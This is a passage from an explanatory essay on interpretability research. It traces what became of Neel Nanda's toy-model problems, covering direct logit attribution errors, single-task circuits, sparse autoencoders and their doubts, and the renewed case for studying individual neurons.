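PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Suppose an early head writes b = (2, 0) and the stream is later a = (2, 5). The ratio is 4/4 = 1, so the head's output is fully present. If another head then adds (−1.8, 0), the stream becomes (0.2, 5) and the ratio falls to 0.1.

In 300 samples of training text, this happened to the output of head 0.2. (This head is unrelated to head 0.2 in the docstring model.) The ratio stayed near 1 through the first two layers and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the output. When the researchers hid head 0.2's output from the value inputs of these heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The later heads were therefore reading head 0.2's output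 and writing its negative.

As a result, direct logit attribution can credit head 0.2 with a large effect that later heads mostly cancel. Across the model's top two predictions at each position, the effects attributed to head 0.2 and to the erasure had a correlation of −0.702. On average, the erasure removed about 61% of the head's apparent contribution. This would be easy to miss. *An adversarial example for Direct Logit Attribution*, a forum post with an earlier version of the study, reported a correlation of only −0.159 when using the erasing heads' entire output, probably because those heads also do many unrelated things.

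The researchers also built four prompts on which direct logit attribution is plainly misleading. In one, the model completes "either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and the method shows head 0.2 favouring "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, the attributed effect hardly changed, so it could not have depended on the sentence. The same replacement strongly affected the other heads they tested.

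Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one model and chose the four answers because they lined up with head 0.2's output, so the examples show that the error can happen but not how often. They recommended using varied prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant bias averages out, and checking the results with activation patching. Their finding supports Nanda's view that direct logit attribution works best on late layers.

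### Models trained on a single task

Other researchers simplify the model further by training it only on the task they want to explain. Adhikari (2025) did this with the name task in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. The known circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small has 26 heads. Adhikari replaced the sentences with short strings of symbols in which two names appear, one of them twice, and the model must give the name that appears once. There were six names and 60 possible strings.

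With one layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about a half. With two heads, it was always right. One head mainly raises both names, while the other raises the correct name and lowers the incorrect one. If c and i are the directions for the two names, their outputs add up to roughly

(c + i) + (c − i) = 2c

and the wrong name cancels out. The actual division is less clean, because the second head also contributes a little to the sum. The fixed format helps too, since the repeated name always comes in the same place. Without information about position, accuracy fell to about 70%.

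Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which solved the task by composition. Hiding the first head's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%. Hiding it from the second head's values cut accuracy by 93%, and hiding it from the keys cut accuracy by 27%.

A model this small can be explained almost completely, whereas the docstring circuit left much of the performance unexplained. But every training batch contained all 60 strings, so there were no unseen examples to test whether the model had learned a general rule. The model also had only one task, so its heads could not show a mixture of jobs like head 1.4's, and the question of what a head does in the rest of the language could not arise. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because those models must do many things at once. The comparison fits this idea but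 doesn't test it, because the two models also differ in almost every other way.

Models trained on a single task can also solve it in different ways. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), three models trained on the same retrieval task used very different circuits after the first relevant head. All three used four heads, although three would have been enough.

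The choice of training examples also partly determines which circuit a single-task model develops. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes small four-layer models that learned to answer from labelled examples in the prompt. In some prompts the labels recurred, and in others each label was new. Models trained on both kinds of prompt, or on recurring labels alone, answered both kinds well without developing a gate that switches retrieval on only when labels recur. The gate appeared only when training penalised retrieval on prompts with new labels. In that setting, four of five training runs learned the task, and all four developed the gate.

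*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a middle course, in which models get broader training but most of their weights are held at zero. In one of these models, closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark takes two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, the other distinguishes single from double, and the head uses the first to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The researchers then ran the same test that head 1.4 failed, checking whether each component kept a single meaning across all the training text, and only some did.

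### Evidence of uptake

It is hard to say how many people worked on Nanda's problems. In September 2025, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* listed no finished work for any of the 23 toy-model problems, and only one person had registered as working on any of them. This is an undercount, because the docstring study had been public since 2023. The spreadsheet also had nothing under two problems from other parts of the series that the `gelu-4l` study bears on, one about misleading direct logit attribution and one about clearing the residual stream. People did use the spreadsheet, since it linked to finished work on other topics, such as sorting lists and addition, so the toy language models may have attracted less interest.

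The studies that appeared are not good evidence that the list worked on its own. Janiak worked on all three studies described here that used Nanda's models. Nanda supervised the docstring study, co-mentored the one on head 1.4, and gave feedback on the third. Unlike the reader with `solu-1l`, these newcomers had a training programme and direct access to Nanda.

Download figures are larger but are a poor measure of how many people used the models. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *SoLU_1L512W_C4_Code* page showed 23,007 downloads of the one-layer SoLU model in a month. Two years earlier, the site had shown 90 for the four-layer version. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain small files as a download, even one that only checks the file's details, and does not remove repeat requests by the same user. Automated software tests can therefore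 add to the total. TransformerLens' *Tests*, the library's guide for contributors, recommends the attention-only toy models for fast tests and tells contributors to load models from the real site.

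## What became of the neuron problems, and why Nanda stopped recommending the list

Problems 1.1 to 1.8 all treat the single neuron as the unit to explain, and there is a good reason to start there. The residual stream's axes have no special meaning, because one could rotate them and adjust the weight matrices to match without changing the model's predictions. In an MLP layer, however, GELU acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the result. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

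SoLU was an attempt to strengthen that incentive, and when Nanda wrote his list the evidence on it was mixed. People could explain more of the neurons in SoLU models, but they were looking at activations from before the extra normalisation step, and the rest of the model reads them after it. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, normalisation removes the overall scale of the layer's output, so the denominator of the softmax cancels out:

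LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

Here LN is the normalisation step. The shrinking of features spread over many neurons comes from the denominator, so it has no effect on the model's predictions. The exponential remains and still favours large activations on single neurons, which may be why some of the benefit survived. The researchers considered their results moderate evidence for superposition.

### Why sparse activations did not produce clean neurons

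Anthropic took the idea further by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, yet many neurons still responded to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explained why with a tiny example. Suppose a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each with its own correct next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off.

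| The neuron is on for | Loss when on | Loss when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | ln 3 | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A or B | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The model predicts better if the neuron stands for two things. Language models train on this kind of loss, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make every neuron stand for only one thing. This makes the SoLU models a less promising source of fully understandable neurons, though it does not rule out finding individual ones.

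### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues instead left the model as it was and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite its activations as a sum of a few learned features. If x is the list of neuron activations at one token, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises

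‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term rewards an accurate copy of x, and the second rewards using few features. Each direction must have length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Korean text produces the activations (3, 4) and academic citations produce (5, 0), so the first neuron responds to both. An autoencoder could learn the directions (0.6, 0.8) for Korean and (1, 0) for citations, and write each activation as 5 times one of them. To detect only citations, it could measure the activations along (1, −0.75), where citations score 5 and Korean text scores 3 − 3 = 0. If it measured along (1, 0) instead, Korean text would score 3. A real autoencoder has more features than there are neurons, so it can separate them only approximately, and only because few are present at once.

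The model in the 2023 study had one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096. They argued that its typical feature was interpretable, and that several features had a specific function that no single neuron matched. They also looked for a simple numerical measure of whether an autoencoder was working, but found none that was satisfactory.

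This was the same sort of model that Nanda had recommended for problem 1.1. Bricken and colleagues explained combinations of neurons instead of individual neurons, so they replaced the problem more than they answered it.

### Autoencoders on Nanda's models

Nanda repeated the experiment the same month on `gelu-1l`, his one-layer GELU model, and described the results in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the activations of the model's 2,048 neurons, using 2 billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on one GPU. When he replaced the real activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model kept 92% of the benefit it gets from its MLP layer. Replacing every activation with its average already keeps 25%, so the scale is generous. He excluded the features that were almost never active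 and looked at the first eight of the rest. Six seemed interpretable, including one that was active on phrases like "and I" and raised the logit for "'ll".

He then checked how many neurons each feature involved. A single neuron accounted well for about 4% of the features, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The other 92% involved many neurons. This surprised Nanda, who could picture how one neuron adds up evidence and becomes active above a threshold, but had no idea how to think about a feature made of so many. The result bears on problem 4.31 in the series, which is about whether a feature in a one-layer model belongs to a few neurons or to many. It suggests many, but the autoencoder may add noise that makes features look more spread out than they are. Nanda also reported that, because of a bug, his code had not kept the directions at length one.

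The total of 16,384 features is misleading too. About 60% of them were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these used the same direction to detect their input. A second autoencoder with a different random start found the same direction. Nanda could not work out what the direction meant. A commenter suggested that these features were useless and on their way to switching off completely, all converging on the direction that activates least often. Nanda found this explanation fairly persuasive.

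Attention heads can also do several unrelated things, as head 1.4 of the docstring model does. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied the method to attention heads in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. For one model, `gelu-2l`, they joined the outputs of all the heads in the second layer into one long vector and trained an autoencoder on it. Each feature's direction divides into one piece per head, and the size of a piece indicates how much that head contributes. About 12 features were active at a time, and the autoencoder's copy of the vector kept 87% of the layer's benefit. The researchers judged 83% of a random sample of 30 features interpretable.

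They studied one of these features in detail. If "board" has followed "black" earlier in a text, the feature activates at the next "black" and raises the logit for "board". The researchers wrote a simple rule for this pattern and compared it with the feature. Strong activations nearly always fitted the rule. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the rule applied but the feature was inactive. They read all 68, and "board" was clearly not a sensible prediction in any of them. Problem 1.8 proposes essentially the same test for neurons. The autoencoders contained hundreds of similar features for other tokens, so researchers can use them to see which tokens an induction head is copying. The researchers estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles, so head 1.4 was probably not unusual.

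In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used `gelu-1l` to test a fix for a flaw in sparse autoencoders. The penalty that keeps most features inactive also makes the active ones too weak. For example, if a feature should have strength 1 and the penalty's weight λ is 1, the loss at strength f is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = ½. A gated autoencoder decides whether a feature is active separately from estimating its strength, and applies the penalty only to the first step. On the neurons of `gelu-1l`, it reproduced the activations more accurately than a standard autoencoder with the same number of active features. The standard one was given 50% more features to learn, to offset the extra compute needed to train the gated version. The improvement also held in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Ratings by humans did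 not establish which version's features were easier to understand.

By 2024, researchers were using the toy models to develop methods, which was not the aim of any of the 23 problems. The models suited this work because experiments on them took little compute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also chose `gelu-1l` because it allowed the closest comparison with Anthropic's 2023 study. However, Nanda co-wrote both 2024 papers, so they are little evidence of how widely researchers other than his collaborators used the models.

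### The notice of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a notice to the introduction of the series. He called the series fairly out of date and said he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on, though he hoped it still had historical value. He noted that it left out sparse autoencoders, which he considered one of the more interesting areas at the time, and he hoped to write a second version one day. In another note on the series' superposition post, he wrote that autoencoders had substantially changed which of that post's problems mattered.

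Nanda objected to the neuron problems because he thought the field now had a more promising way to approach the same difficulty. He did not say that anyone had solved them, or that they were mistaken. His judgement that the other approach was more promising looks less secure in 2026 than it did in 2024.

### Doubts about autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to check whether an autoencoder has found them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. The activations combined 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the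 most common ones, while the fourth found 43%.

The researchers then trained autoencoders on real models, chiefly Gemma-2-2B, alongside versions that kept some of their weights at or near random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the copy | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
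| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the partly random versions could still learn a good deal, because it let each direction move until its cosine with its starting value fell to 0.8. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a direction that moves that far can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature that training might favour. Even so, the small gaps show that a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's real features.

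Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders with the neurons they were supposed to improve on. In Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoder scored 0.846 at detecting known concepts and the neurons scored 0.827. The neurons did better on a test of whether several features split up one simple concept. When the researchers inspected features by hand, they found recognisable concepts about equally easily in both. But a transformer with random weights scored 0.798 on the detection test, so the similar scores may show that the test is easy rather than that neurons are good units.

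In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through MLP neurons and found that these were as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. This evidence is more relevant to Nanda's problems, which were about how a model computes its predictions and not just what one can read from its activations.

### The renewed case for neurons

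Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire makes the strongest claim for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Cammarata worked with Chris Olah on the image-model circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, and now thinks they misread it. They thought the network was spreading a car feature over unrelated dog neurons to store it for later use, but no later neuron reads that combination.

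A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a "neuron pole". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of these poles have one main function and another 7% or so have two related ones. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent jumble to neurons gradually expanding to detect related things. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

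In Anthropic's one-layer model of 2023, by contrast, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata credits the difference to better tools and newer models. If the tools explain most of it, the neurons of `gelu-1l` might look much easier to interpret today. If the newer models explain most of it, a one-layer model was a poor place to look for the first fully understood neuron, and Nanda's advice to start the search there was mistaken. The 90% figure doesn't show which matters more, and Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

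*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, gives more exact evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers traced what drives a neuron and how later neurons use its output, and had AI agents write a short description of the neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict strong activations token by token well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron. This goes further than problem 1.8, which asked for neurons that a short program could imitate, though a description in English is less exact than code. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

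They also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its loss by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed at each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This is an argument for studying small models, though not one Nanda made, because a complete account of one prediction gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron in it is easy to describe.

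At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, changed the test for a clean neuron to include what it adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on two unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

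This is a weaker requirement than having only one meaning, since a neuron can meet it while responding to very different texts. It does suggest a better way to begin problem 1.1, which is to look at the neuron's effect on the logits before looking at Neuroscope's examples of what activates it.

Neurons also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but needed no labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team now puts this kind of usefulness ahead of complete explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into parts it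 could fully understand. It now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

The 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers comes closest to the kind of explanation that problem 1.1 requires. Researchers trained these models to have so few connections per neuron that they could trace circuits neuron by neuron, as they did for closing quotation marks. But problem 1.1 requires the same depth of explanation for a model with ordinary dense weights, such as `gelu-1l`, where each neuron reads from all 512 dimensions of the residual stream.
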